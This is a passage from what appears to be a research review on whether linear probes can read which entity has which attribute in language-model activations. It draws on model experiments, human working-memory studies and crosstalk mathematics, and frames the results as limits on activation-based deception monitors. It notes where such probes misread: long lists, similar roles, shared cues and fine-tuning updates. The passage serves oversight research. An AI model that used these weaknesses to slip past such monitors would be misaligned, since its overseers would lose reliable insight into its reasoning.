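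Language models show the same gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) could often decode which category a concept belonged to in Qwen3 14B, but the directions it found only weakly affected the model's predictions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into smaller features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features flipped 6% when they mattered only to the probe and 1% when they were chosen at random.

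The binding subspace is better supported than most probes because it comes from changes in the model's answers and passes the swapping test. The domain probes have no such support. However, patching tests the binding subspace as a whole, so the metric could still depend on directions within it that the model doesn't use.

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) looked directly for unused bindings in 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, added 64 random tokens, and asked which action went with one of the nouns. They trained a linear probe on the activation at the end of the question, so unlike a propositional probe, it can only read a fact that the prompt asks about. They then looked at the questions the models got wrong.

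On those questions, the probe identified the correct action about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight actions. Accuracy was close to chance for some models but 65% for OPT-1.3B. As a control, the researchers kept the list fixed and changed only the noun in the question. The probe's output matched the new question far more often than chance, so it wasn't just detecting any action in the prompt. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for long prompts with competing variables, where a probe on the last layer identified the right value in 74% of the cases where the model answered wrongly.

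Ravulapalli and colleagues then pushed the activations toward the probe's reading whenever that reading differed from the model's answer. On a six-pair version of the task, this raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. Random pushes of the same size fixed far fewer errors. The intervention also made some correct answers wrong, up to about a third of them in the worst model.

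So these models often represented the right pairing in a form that could have changed their answer, but still answered wrongly. This is unfaithful output in the earlier sense, but there is no reason to suspect a motive. A monitor that treats every disagreement between probe and answer as dishonesty would raise false alarms.

A model that answers wrongly when a probe reads the right binding has not necessarily lost that binding on the way to its answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example. Suppose the right answer is A or B with equal probability. The model always gives A a score of 0, and gives B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. A always scores higher, so the model always answers A and is wrong half the time. A probe of its activations could be right on every one of those errors. But anyone who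 saw the score for B could also work out the right answer, so the model has not lost the information.

In Pythia-1.4B, late in training, a decoder given only the model's scores for the possible answers did about as well on the model's errors as one given the whole final activation. The sample was small, but it provides no evidence that the binding disappears before the output.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also followed models through the later stages of training, where developers teach them to follow instructions. The accuracy of a probe fitted only once changed differently from the accuracy of one refitted at each stage. A monitor would therefore need new checks whenever the developer updates the model. A similar mismatch may explain some of the propositional probes' losses on the backdoored model.

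## How many bindings can be read at once?

The evidence for propositional probes covers only two people at a time. As a passage mentions more people, either the model or the probe could fail to match each person with the right attributes. Psychologists have long studied a similar limit in human memory. They mainly disagree about whether memory can hold only a fixed number of items or becomes less precise as items are added, and the same distinction is useful for models and probes.

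### The human limit

In 1997 Steven Luck and Edward Vogel tested how much people remember from a glance. Participants saw a display of coloured bars at various angles, then a second display 900 milliseconds later, and said whether anything had changed. According to *Attention and binding in visual working memory*, accuracy dropped when the display had more than three or four objects.

Luck and Vogel also asked people to remember only the colours of the bars, only their angles, or both. *The Guidance of Attentional Selectivity in Visual Search Is Always Feature‐Based* recounts that accuracy was the same in all three conditions for displays of two, four and six bars, even though remembering both doubled the number of features. People could also remember as many objects with four features each as with one, so they could remember sixteen features across four objects. Luck and Vogel concluded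 that memory stores whole objects, with their features already bound, and that only the number of objects matters. Nelson Cowan later estimated that people can hold about four items in general if they can't rehearse or group them.

If a language model had this kind of limit, the number of people in a passage would matter but the number of facts about each person would not. The claim about whole objects has not held up well, though. *Object-based visual working memory* reports that many studies found the same benefit for features of different kinds, such as colour and angle, but several failed to find it for objects with two colours. *Real-world objects are not stored in holistic representations in visual working memory* cites many studies in which people stored an object's features at least partly independently. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* concludes that objects and features both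 matter.

Theories of memory differ on what happens as the number of objects grows. On the *slot* view, memory has a few places that each hold one object. Someone with four slots remembers each of four objects as precisely as a single object, but has to guess about a fifth. On the *resource* view, which Paul Bays and Masud Husain defend, all the objects share a limited resource, so each new object makes the memory of the others less exact. Tests that ask people to notice large changes can't easily distinguish these views, because a slightly imprecise memory of red is still good enough to detect a change to green.

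Steven Frankland and colleagues have argued that reusable codes limit a mind to a few bindings at once. A mind that uses the same representation of "red" for every red thing can immediately understand a red object it has never seen. But if two objects are in view, their shared representations interfere with each other. Using a separate unit for each combination of features would avoid the interference, but those units could not be reused.

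Language models partly avoid this trade-off because each mention of "Laos" has its own activation. The trade-off should therefore apply mainly where several facts must share one activation, such as at the end of a sentence or question.

### How crosstalk grows with the number of pairs

We can calculate the interference between facts that do share one vector. When a reader queries a tensor product with the role **r**<sub>i</sub>, it gets the right filler plus every other filler, each weighted by **r**<sub>i</sub> · **r**<sub>j</sub>, where **r**<sub>j</sub> is that other filler's role. Suppose there are N role-filler pairs and the roles are random unit vectors with d entries.

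1. Rotate the space so that **r**<sub>i</sub> = (1, 0, …, 0). This doesn't change any dot products, and **r**<sub>i</sub> · **r**<sub>j</sub> is now just the first entry of **r**<sub>j</sub>.
2. The squares of the d entries of **r**<sub>j</sub> add up to 1. No entry is special, so each square is 1/d on average.
3. If the fillers are orthogonal and have length 1, the squared length of the crosstalk is the sum of the N − 1 squared weights, or (N − 1)/d on average.

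The typical length of the crosstalk is therefore

√((N − 1)/d),

compared with a length of 1 for the right filler. With 1,000 dimensions, this is 0.1 for 11 pairs and 0.32 for 101 pairs.

The harm this noise does depends on how it is spread across the fillers. In a full tensor product with orthogonal fillers, each wrong filler has a weight of around 1/√d, or 0.03, so a reader that picks the strongest filler will still get the right answer. In a vector symbolic architecture, where the other fillers come back scrambled, the noise typically changes the score of every candidate in the vocabulary by about √(N/d).

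Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, worked out what this does to accuracy. They found that many vector symbolic architectures behave alike, and that one quantity largely determines how well a reader does. In the notation used here, it is s = √(d/N), the inverse of the noise. If the reader chooses among V possible fillers, the probability that it picks the right one is

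p = ∫ φ(h) [Φ(h + s)]<sup>V−1</sup> dh.

Here h is the noise on the right filler's score, and φ(h) is its normal density. Φ(h + s) is the probability that a given wrong filler scores lower than the right one, and the readout is correct only if all V − 1 wrong fillers do.

Take d = 1,000 and V = 16, the number of countries in the propositional-probe experiments. The formula gives:

| Pairs in one vector | Noise on each candidate | Reader picks the right filler |
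|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.22 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.32 | 89% |
| 200 | 0.45 | 67% |
| 400 | 0.63 | 45% |

Guessing would be right 6% of the time. As in the resource view, adding pairs smoothly lowers accuracy for all of them, and there is no fixed number of pairs at which the vector is full.

"Capacity" can mean the total information a reader can recover, or how much it can recover while getting almost every answer right. Frady and colleagues measured the total, and found that it peaks when many individual answers are wrong. With 27 possible symbols, the peak is nearly 0.4 bits for each number in the vector, compared with about 0.27 bits if almost every answer has to be right. A monitor that needs to know whether the model or the user is the deceiver has to get that particular answer right, so it can't rely on the higher figure.

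They also found that using regression in the readout to account for how the stored items vary together can reduce crosstalk. This method is similar in spirit to Smolensky's unbinding vectors. It helps when N × V is no larger than roughly d, which in the example means up to about 60 pairs.

Recovery can be less accurate with real concept vectors than with random ones. In *Sutra*, Leonhart (2026) bound noun vectors from three text-embedding models to random roles, added the results together and tried to recover each noun from the sum, choosing from a vocabulary of 84. With eight pairs, accuracy was 100% for all three models. With 48 pairs, Frady and colleagues' formula predicts about 64%, 92% and 98% for vectors of 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers, but Leonhart measured 42%, 93% and 72%. A likely reason for the two shortfalls is that embeddings of different nouns resemble one another, which makes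 the right noun harder to tell from the rest.

These results used *rotation binding*, in which each role rotates the filler in its own way. When Leonhart multiplied the vectors entry by entry, as in Gayler's scheme, accuracy at eight pairs was 88% for one text model and below 10% for the other two. So a scheme's textbook capacity can be a poor guide to its capacity with learned vectors.

The formula depends only on the ratio of pairs to dimensions, so a vector of 50 numbers would fall to 89% at about five pairs. Propositional probes use a binding subspace with 50 dimensions, but they compare activations from separate tokens and never read a sum of all the pairs, so the formula doesn't explain why they do poorly with three people.

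### How many entities does one token hold?

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) measured how much information about several entities a language model stores in the activation at one token. They gave Qwen3-32B four-sentence descriptions of eight characters. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. They then trained a probe to identify the trait of every character introduced so far, using only the activation at a single full stop.

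The probe was nearly perfect for the character being described and did well for the previous one. Accuracy dropped for characters further back, except for the first, whose trait remained readable deep into the passage. The model therefore doesn't spread its capacity evenly over the characters, contrary to the assumption in the random-vector calculation.

The two most readable traits were also in different formats. The directions for "the current character is brave" had little in common with those for "the previous character is brave". Bogdan and Lindsey call these formats slots, although they are directions in one activation, not separate places. A probe with one format got 30% of all the traits right, a probe with two got 47%, and a probe with four got 56%. Someone who tested only the single-format probe would have underestimated how much the activation contains.

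The model made limited use of the second format. In shorter lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", patching Bob's tokens changed the model's answer about who came after Alice, but had almost no effect on whether the model said that anyone was tall, even though those tokens contain Alice's trait. The model used Alice's own tokens to answer that question. A probe that reads Alice's height from Bob's tokens would be correct, but it would be reading a copy that the model does not use to answer whether anyone is tall.

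Some sentences prevent a model from keeping its bindings separate. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.", "food" is both what Alice prepares and what Bob consumes, and neither pairing is complete before that word. Bogdan and Lindsey asked models to complete statements such as "Bob is the one who prepares". Guessing would score 50%, and a model that stored just one of the two pairings and guessed the other would score 75%. Qwen3-32B scored barely above 50%, and much larger open models were often wrong. Most models were almost perfect when four separate sentences stated the same facts.

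Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded on the difficult version. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the failure is probably not a limit of current frontier models. Nobody knows how the successful models do it. They might store both bindings at "food", or one there and the other at the full stop. A propositional probe would fail in either case, because it returns only one name for each attribute.

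### How many pairs can a language model recall?

In most text, each fact has its own tokens, and the limit is how many facts a model can look up. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured this limit in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, using lists of K pairs, each giving an entity and its task. The prompt ended with a question about one entity, and the model had to choose that entity's task from 25 action words, so guessing would be right 4% of the time.

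They summarise each model by its *K*<sub>50</sub>, the number of pairs at which it has lost half of its advantage over guessing. If p(K) is the model's accuracy with K pairs and b is the accuracy of guessing, the performance it retains is

r(K) = (p(K) − b) / (p(1) − b).

K<sub>50</sub> is the value of K at which a smooth curve fitted to r(K) crosses one half. For a model that recalls a single pair 96% of the time, accuracy has fallen to 50% at K<sub>50</sub>.

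In 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, K<sub>50</sub> grew with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.820. The fitted line gives roughly 11 pairs for a model with a billion parameters, and a model ten times larger would have a K<sub>50</sub> about 6.6 times higher. The fit has an R² of 0.73, so individual models can be far from the line. For example, OPT-1.3B had a K<sub>50</sub> of 38, almost three times the fitted value for its size.

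Ravulapalli and Chadha found this law after looking at the data, and the 11 models come from only four families. The confidence interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25, so capacity might grow more slowly or faster than model size. The law also fails outside the range of model sizes it was based on. It predicts that a transformer with 5 million parameters can handle 0.14 of a pair, but one they trained directly on the task could handle about four. This makes it unsafe to extrapolate up to frontier models.

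They also ran a coarser test on 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, recording the first list length at which performance fell below the halfway point. This threshold ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the test's maximum. Here size mattered less than the training recipe (the data, architecture and training methods together). The median threshold was 3 for models with pre-2023 recipes and 16 for those with newer ones. The threshold for Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million parameters to 12 billion, whereas for Qwen2.5 it rose from 3 pairs at 0.5 billion to at least 24 at 3 billion, then fell to 16 at 7 billion.

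The two groups overlap, since the older OPT-6.7B reached 24 and the newer OLMoE only 6. In the finer data on models up to 3 billion parameters, recipe had no detectable effect after controlling for size, but only three of those models had newer recipes. The recipes also differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters.

For monitoring, K<sub>50</sub> makes capacity look larger than it is, because nobody would rely on a model that retains only half of its performance. The fitted curve has the form

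r(K) = 1 / (1 + (K/K<sub>50</sub>)<sup>β</sup>),

where β sets how steeply performance falls. Suppose K<sub>50</sub> is 20 and β is 1, which is within the range that Ravulapalli and Chadha found. Then r(K) falls to 0.9 when K/20 = 1/9, or at about two pairs. Models with a higher K<sub>50</sub> also tended to have a lower β, and so a more gradual decline that starts earlier relative to K<sub>50</sub>. The model with the highest K<sub>50</sub> is therefore not necessarily the one that can recall the most pairs reliably.

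Irrelevant text also lowers accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha put 256 random tokens between a list of eight pairs and the question. Across eight models, accuracy ranged from 27% to 96% without the random tokens and from 10% to 31% with them. Even with one pair, the tokens typically lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Long stretches of code or search results in an agent's log might have a similar effect, though random tokens are an extreme case.

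Crosstalk may not be the cause of these declines, although they look like its effects. If it were, a model should make more errors when the vectors for its entities overlap more. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried to predict which questions each of seven models would get wrong. The pair's position in the list was a useful predictor, and overlap between the entities' vectors added almost nothing. They measured overlap at the entity's own token, which comes before its task, so crosstalk could still occur at later tokens. So far, the older theory predicts the direction of the effect better than its cause.

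### Models and people reading the same stories

Lists of pairs are unusual text, and people don't read them the way they read stories. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) gave people and models the same short stories, in which someone tidies a room and puts things like keys and scarves into boxes and drawers. The simplest stories had one object and one location. The hardest ones that people read had three objects, three locations and overlapping movements.

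The study recruited 48 people and excluded those who scored below 50% on a task. Participants had up to 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer. Accuracy fell from 87% for the simplest stories to 65% for the hardest when they had to name an object's final location, and from 89% to 76% when they only had to choose between two options. People did no better on objects that the story mentioned more recently, so the difficulty seems to come from the number of things to track rather than the length of the story.

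Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to 100% accuracy at every level of complexity, including a harder four-object level that people didn't attempt. Smaller models became less accurate as complexity increased, as people did. On the two-option version, the Pythia models improved from 54% at 70 million parameters to 90% at 12 billion, and reached human level at 410 million. Replacing the objects with made-up words or absurd choices, such as a volcano in a drawer, changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models were not just guessing based on where such objects usually go.

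Pythia's results look much better here than in the study of lists, where even the largest model had a threshold of four pairs. But the stories never had more than four objects, and choosing between two options is easier than choosing among 25. Large models beat hurried readers at small loads, but Drożdż and Heilbron did not find a level hard enough to show where those models would fail. None of these studies measured such a limit for the frontier models of late 2026.

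### The probe's limit and the model's limit

We can't tell from a model's accuracy how well a probe will do. Ravulapalli and colleagues published figures that allow a rough comparison for lists of eight pairs followed by 64 random tokens. The probe's figures come from asking about every entity in a list in turn, so the questions weren't exactly the same, but the model and the probe chose from the same 25 tasks.

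| Model | Model's answers correct | Probe's readings correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 52% |
| OPT-1.3B | 54% | 75% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 26% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 27% | 21% |

For OPT-1.3B and Pythia-1.4B, the probe could read many pairings that the model failed to use. For Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the probe did slightly worse than the model.

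A model's accuracy curve can't show whether the model lost pairings or kept them but failed to retrieve them. Suppose a model is right 52% of the time when guessing would give 4%. It must be retrieving the answer half of the time and guessing otherwise, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.52. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that the model could have lost half of the pairings, or kept all of them and failed to retrieve half. A probe might read every pairing if the model kept them all, but it would have nothing to read for any that were lost.

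These probes read the end of a question, where the model had already done much of the lookup, an advantage a propositional probe doesn't have.

It might also use only part of the information that the model uses. *Mixing Mechanisms* tested how nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, retrieve facts from lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". With 20 such facts, position alone determined the answer near the start and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2b's behaviour in the middle. There the model also used two other mechanisms. One finds the answer through the word in the question, so that "Ann" leads to whatever is bound to Ann. The other uses a pointer to the answer itself, which the model retrieved earlier. A simulation that combined all three mechanisms closely matched the models' predictions.

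The three mechanisms suggest that a probe which matches words by their order tags will fail first in the middle of long lists. It would start misreading the model while the list is still short enough for the model to answer correctly. None of the experiments described here tested this by adding entities and comparing a propositional probe with its model at each step.

A model can also get around its limits by reasoning in writing. Bogdan and Lindsey note that it can restate "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" as two sentences, so that each fact has its own tokens. A probe that failed on the original might succeed on the restated version, but this would only help with facts that the model writes down.

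### How small errors add up

Even a very accurate probe will often get something wrong in a long passage. If it reads each of N bindings correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it reads all of them correctly with probability p<sup>N</sup>. For 20 bindings at 98% each, this is 0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.67.

| Accuracy for each binding | All 5 right | All 20 right | All 50 right |
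|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 78% |

A monitor that raised an alarm whenever its reading disagreed with the text would therefore flag a third of passages with 20 bindings, even if the model had understood every passage. To read all 20 bindings correctly in 95% of passages, the monitor would need to be about 99.7% accurate on each one.

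Errors are unlikely to be independent, however. Ravulapalli and Chadha give limits that hold whether or not they are. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, so if each of 20 bindings is read correctly in 98% of passages, all 20 must be read correctly in at least 60% of passages. The upper limit is 98%, which would be reached if all the errors fell in the same passages.

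Swap errors would put the figure somewhere in between. If Alice gets Bob's country and Bob gets Alice's, one confusion produces two wrong bindings. Suppose the 20 people form ten pairs, and each pair's countries are swapped independently in 2% of passages. Each binding is right 98% of the time, but all 20 are right in 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 82%, of passages. The same accuracy per binding can therefore give different numbers of faulty passages, depending on which errors occur together.

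## Which entities get mistaken for one another?

A monitor's errors come singly or in clusters depending on which entities it confuses. Experiments suggest that people are more likely to assign one thing's attributes to another when the two are close together, belong to the same group or resemble each other. If probes fail in the same way, a developer could predict which people or programs in a log a monitor is most likely to mix up, and test those cases first.

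### Illusory conjunctions

Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt (1982) showed people coloured letters for a fraction of a second and found that they sometimes reported one letter in another letter's colour. Psychologists call these errors *illusory conjunctions*. Prinzmetal (1981), in *Principles of feature integration in visual perception*, describes one version of the task. Three coloured letters appeared with black digits on either side. People reported the digits, then said whether the display had contained a target, such as a red N. Some displays without the target had one of these combinations:

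- a green N and a red X, so both "red" and "N" were present but belonged to different letters
- a green N and a brown X, so nothing was red

People wrongly reported the target in 35% of displays of the first kind and 22% of the second. Mistaking green for red could cause this error in either kind, but only the first contained red that people could wrongly attach to the N. The 13-point gap is therefore evidence that people combined features wrongly and didn't just misperceive colours.

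Treisman argued that binding requires attention, which the digits had spread too thinly. The errors disappeared in an experiment without the digit task. But *Illusory conjunctions*, a 1995 critique, objects that this comparison also changed how long people saw the display and how soon they answered. In *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, Henderson and McClelland (2020) attribute most published cases to crowding, the interference between closely spaced items. They cite an experiment in which colours moved between neighbouring letters even when people could look for 15 seconds. In their own experiments with widely spaced letters, errors depended on where the target was relative to the digits, and hardly at all on where the other letter was. So people do make these errors, but inattention is at best part of the cause.

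Prinzmetal's own experiment is more useful for predicting *which* features people join. Twelve people saw two rows of circles for about 80 milliseconds and said whether any circle contained a plus sign. In the key trials none did, but one circle contained a vertical line and another a horizontal line. People reported a plus 22% of the time when these two circles were in the same row, and 15% when they were in different rows but equally far apart. With two parallel lines, which can't form a plus, the figures were 7% and 5%. Prinzmetal, Treiman and Rho found in *How to see a reading unit* that syllables act as groups in the same way when people misjoin a word's letters and colours.

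In a text, the equivalent of a row might be a clause or a sentence. Take "Alice, who manages Bob, lives in Laos. Carol lives in Peru." If grouping matters, a probe that assigns Laos to the wrong person should pick Bob more often than Carol. This prediction comes from Prinzmetal's result, and none of the probe experiments described so far tested it.

### Separating swaps from guesses

A wrong answer can also be a plain guess. To tell guesses from swaps, memory researchers use features that vary continuously, such as colours on a wheel. People see several items, get one feature of one item as a cue, and use a dial to reproduce another of its features. Bays, Catalao and Husain (2009) modelled the answers as a mixture of three kinds of response:

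p(x) = α φ(x − t) + (β/m) Σ<sub>k</sub> φ(x − n<sub>k</sub>) + γ/2π.

Here x is the answer, t is the cued item's true value, n<sub>k</sub> are the values of the m other items, and φ is a bell curve wrapped around the wheel. The weights add up to 1, where α is the share of answers about the right item, β is the share of swaps and γ is the share of random guesses. Swaps and guesses look alike if we only measure how far the answer is from t, but swaps cluster around the values of the other items.

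The estimates can be badly wrong if people's errors don't follow the assumed bell curve. Bays (2016), in *Evaluating and excluding swap errors in analogue tests of working memory*, therefore offers a method that doesn't need one:

1. Pick an item in the display and measure how far each answer was from its value. Treat each difference as an arrow of length 1, pointing at that angle, and average the arrows over many trials. If the answers cluster around the item's value, the average is long. If they are unrelated to it, the average is close to zero.
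2. Do this for every item. Because the experimenters chose the values at random, only answers about item k contribute to its average, which has length p<sub>k</sub>R. Here p<sub>k</sub> is the share of answers about item k, and R is the length we would get if every answer were about it.
3. The shares add up to 1, so the lengths add up to R. Dividing the cued item's length by this total gives the share of answers about the right item.

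For example, if the cued item's length is 0.60 and three other items have lengths of 0.05 each, the total is 0.75. People would then report the right item in 0.60/0.75 = 80% of trials and make swap errors in the other 20%.

Bays applied this method to nine published studies, with over 100,000 trials in total, and estimated that swaps made up less than 2% of answers for two items and 37% for eight. An earlier estimate for eight items was 16.5%. *There Is no Theory-Free Measure of "Swaps" in Visual Working Memory Experiments* (Williams, Robinson and Brady, 2022) argues that any such figure depends on a model of memory. Bays's method assumes that choosing the wrong item is independent of remembering an item imprecisely, so the 37% is uncertain. Bays also found that when the cue was a location, people most often swapped in the item nearest to it.

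In some tasks, almost all errors are swaps. In *Remembering Who Was Where*, people had to put faces back where they had seen them, and in 93% of their errors they put a face where another face had been. This share didn't rise as the number of faces increased from two to four.

Simple arithmetic can separate a language model's swaps from its guesses. Suppose a passage mentions four of 16 possible countries. A random wrong answer would be one of the other three mentioned countries 3/15, or 20%, of the time. If 80% of a model's wrong answers are mentioned countries, then 75% of its errors are swaps and 25% are guesses, because 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8. This calculation does not help with propositional probes, which can only choose among the names they detect. If they detect the words perfectly, every binding error is a swap, and the useful evidence is which name the probe picks.

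### Similar cues produce swaps

In *Neural Architecture for Feature Binding in Visual Working Memory*, Schneegans and Bays (2017) tested whether people swap items because the items have similar cues. Eight people saw six coloured discs on a circle for two seconds. After a one-second gap, they were given one disc's colour and had to report its location, or were given its location and had to report its colour. They mostly swapped discs of similar colours when cued by colour, and discs that were close together when cued by location.

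They explain this with a model in which noisy neural activity stores each disc's colour and location. To answer a colour cue, the model decodes a colour for every disc, picks the disc whose decoded colour is closest to the cue, and reports its location. A swap happens when noise makes the wrong disc's decoded colour the closest. People remembered colours less precisely than locations, so the fitted model made swaps on 50.5% of trials with colour cues and 15.8% with location cues.

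McMaster, Tomić and colleagues (2022) tested this account in *Swap errors in visual working memory are fully explained by cue-feature variability* by making the cue feature harder to remember. Swaps increased by about the amount they had predicted from how precisely people could report that feature. "Fully explained" may be too strong, since *A flexible Bayesian non-parametric mixture model reveals multiple dependencies of swap errors* (2025) finds that swaps depend on several factors.

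In a second experiment, Schneegans and Bays used bars that differed in colour, angle and location. The results fitted a model in which memory links colour to angle only through their shared location. Someone who picks the wrong location should therefore also report the wrong bar's colour or angle. Order of mention might play the same role in a language model as location does in this one. If so, a probe that misreads the tag at "Alice" should give her Bob's country, food and job, whereas one that misreads the tag at "Laos" should assign only that country to the wrong person. A developer could use this pattern to find which tags the probe reads badly, although nobody seems to have tried it.

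### How similar can two roles be?

The recovery formula for tensor products also predicts that the fillers of similar roles can be swapped. If two roles have a cosine similarity of 0.8, a query scores the right filler at 1.0 and the wrong one at 0.8, so the wrong filler wins if noise shifts the difference between the scores by more than 0.2.

If each score has independent random noise with standard deviation σ, the difference between the two scores has standard deviation σ√2. For roles with cosine *c*, the wrong filler wins with probability

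Φ(−(1 − *c*) / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives:

| Cosine between the roles | Swaps with noise of 0.1 | Swaps with noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | almost none | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 24% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 43% |

Noise that is harmless when roles are dissimilar causes frequent errors when they are similar, even at the same level. A monitor could therefore have excellent average accuracy and still confuse "the agent that wrote the code" with "the agent that revised the code" a quarter of the time.

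A probe could do better by querying with Smolensky's unbinding vector, which cancels the second role's filler completely. At a cosine of 0.8, this vector is 1.67 times as long as the role vector, so it amplifies noise in the stored grid by the same factor. But the gap between the two fillers grows from 0.2 to 1, and with noise of 0.2 the swap rate falls from 24% to about 2%. Similar roles are therefore mainly a problem for probes that weren't trained on both of them.

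These swap rates are derived, not measured. The closest test on a language model is Feng and Steinhardt's experiment with mixed binding vectors, which measured the model's answers rather than a probe's readings.

### Shared cues, types and descriptions

Facts can also compete because they share exactly the same cue. John Anderson (1974) had participants memorise sentences that put a person in a place, such as a hippie in a park. Some people and places appeared in one sentence and others in up to three. The more facts participants had learned about a person or place, the longer they took to recognise any one of those facts. Psychologists call this the *fan effect*, because the facts fan out from a shared concept.

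A tensor product with names as roles gives a similar result. If Alice was born in Peru and lives in Laos, querying with "Alice" returns both countries at full strength, even without noise. If three facts match a query equally well, attention would give each a third of its weight. To choose between them, the model or probe also needs the relation. A probe that reads only names should therefore get the person right but mix up that person's attributes, and it could struggle to distinguish "Alice reported the fraud" from "Alice committed the fraud". This prediction is an inference, and no propositional-probe experiment has varied the number of facts of the same type about one person.

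Readers have similar trouble when several nouns fit the same description, an effect psychologists call *similarity-based interference*. Peter Gordon and colleagues (2001) found that people read phrases like "the barber that the lawyer admired" more easily when a name such as "Joe" replaced "the lawyer". Julie Van Dyke and Brian McElree (2006) had people memorise words such as "table", "sink" and "truck" before reading a sentence about a boat. These words slowed readers more when the verb was "fixed", which suits all of these objects, than when it was "sailed".

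By analogy, a monitor should have more trouble with "the agent that the other agent reported" than with "the agent that Maria reported". But slow reading and the slow recognition in Anderson's experiment are not swap errors, so they are weaker evidence about probes than the colour experiments.

Stereotypes can also lead a model to assign an attribute to the wrong person, as in the gender test of the propositional probe. Dai and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of passage. One might place a nurse in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, then give the gender of the person living in each country. They read the order number of the matching person from the activation at "male" or "female". The reading was correct 95% of the time when the facts fitted the stereotype and 94% when they didn't, which is better than the accuracy reported for the propositional probe. An order number may contain little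 information about gender stereotypes. However, these passages had only two people, and order is much less reliable in longer lists.

### Three ways to find an answer

Models don't rely on order alone. To retrieve what Tim loves, a model can use his place in the list (*positional* retrieval), whatever is bound to the word "Tim" (*lexical*) or a pointer directly to the answer, "tea" (*reflexive*). Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger identified these three mechanisms in *Mixing Mechanisms*.

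The reflexive kind helps when the question is who loves tea. The activation at "Tim" can't contain the information that he loves tea, because "tea" comes later, so lexical retrieval can't find him by searching for "tea". But the activation at "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim", which the model can follow.

All three normally lead to the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. The experimenters separated them with two prompts:

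| Group | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They ran the second prompt and saved the activation at its last token, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. They then patched it into a run of the first prompt. If the activation carried a position, it would point to group 2 and the model would answer "jam". If it carried the name "Ann", the answer would be "ale", which is what Ann loves in the first prompt. If it carried a pointer to "pie", the answer would be "pie". If the patch had no effect, the answer would still be "tea".

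An answer of "pie" could also mean that the activation already contained the answer. To rule this out, the experimenters replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which was absent from the first. Patching at the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. So the earlier activation held a pointer that had nothing to point to in the first prompt, and the answer appeared only at the next layer.

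The main experiments covered nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on two tasks. Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-7B were also tested on all ten tasks, which ranged from laboratory experiments to Python dictionaries. The pattern was similar throughout. In the middle of a 20-group list, where position had little influence, many of the answers that none of the three mechanisms predicted came from groups near the one the patched position indicated.

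The mechanism that compensated depended on the answer's position in its group. Models relied mostly on reflexive retrieval when the answer came first, on lexical retrieval when it came last, and on both when it was in between. Padding shorter lists with filler to match the length of the 20-group lists changed the results only slightly, so the number of groups mattered more than the length of the text.

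The researchers combined the mechanisms in one equation for the score of the answer in group *i*:

Y<sub>i</sub> = w<sub>pos</sub> N(i; i<sub>P</sub>, σ²) + w<sub>lex</sub>[i = i<sub>L</sub>] + w<sub>ref</sub>[i = i<sub>R</sub>].

i<sub>P</sub>, i<sub>L</sub> and i<sub>R</sub> are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. The square brackets equal 1 when the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each favour exactly one group. N is a bell curve, so the positional term also favours neighbouring groups. The curve's width σ and the lexical and reflexive weights all change along the list.

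On a task about musicians, the equation's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to Gemma-2-2b's answer probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the paper's "95% agreement", which compares whole probability distributions, so it doesn't mean that the equation predicts 95% of answers. An equation that used only the exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every group the same probability. Keeping all three mechanisms but removing the spread to neighbouring groups lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.85.

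The equation did about as well for Qwen2.5-7B and on a second task, but the researchers fitted its weights separately each time. These results are good evidence that the three mechanisms are enough to describe how models answer questions about lists, but they don't show that one set of weights would work for every model or text.

### What a positional probe should get wrong

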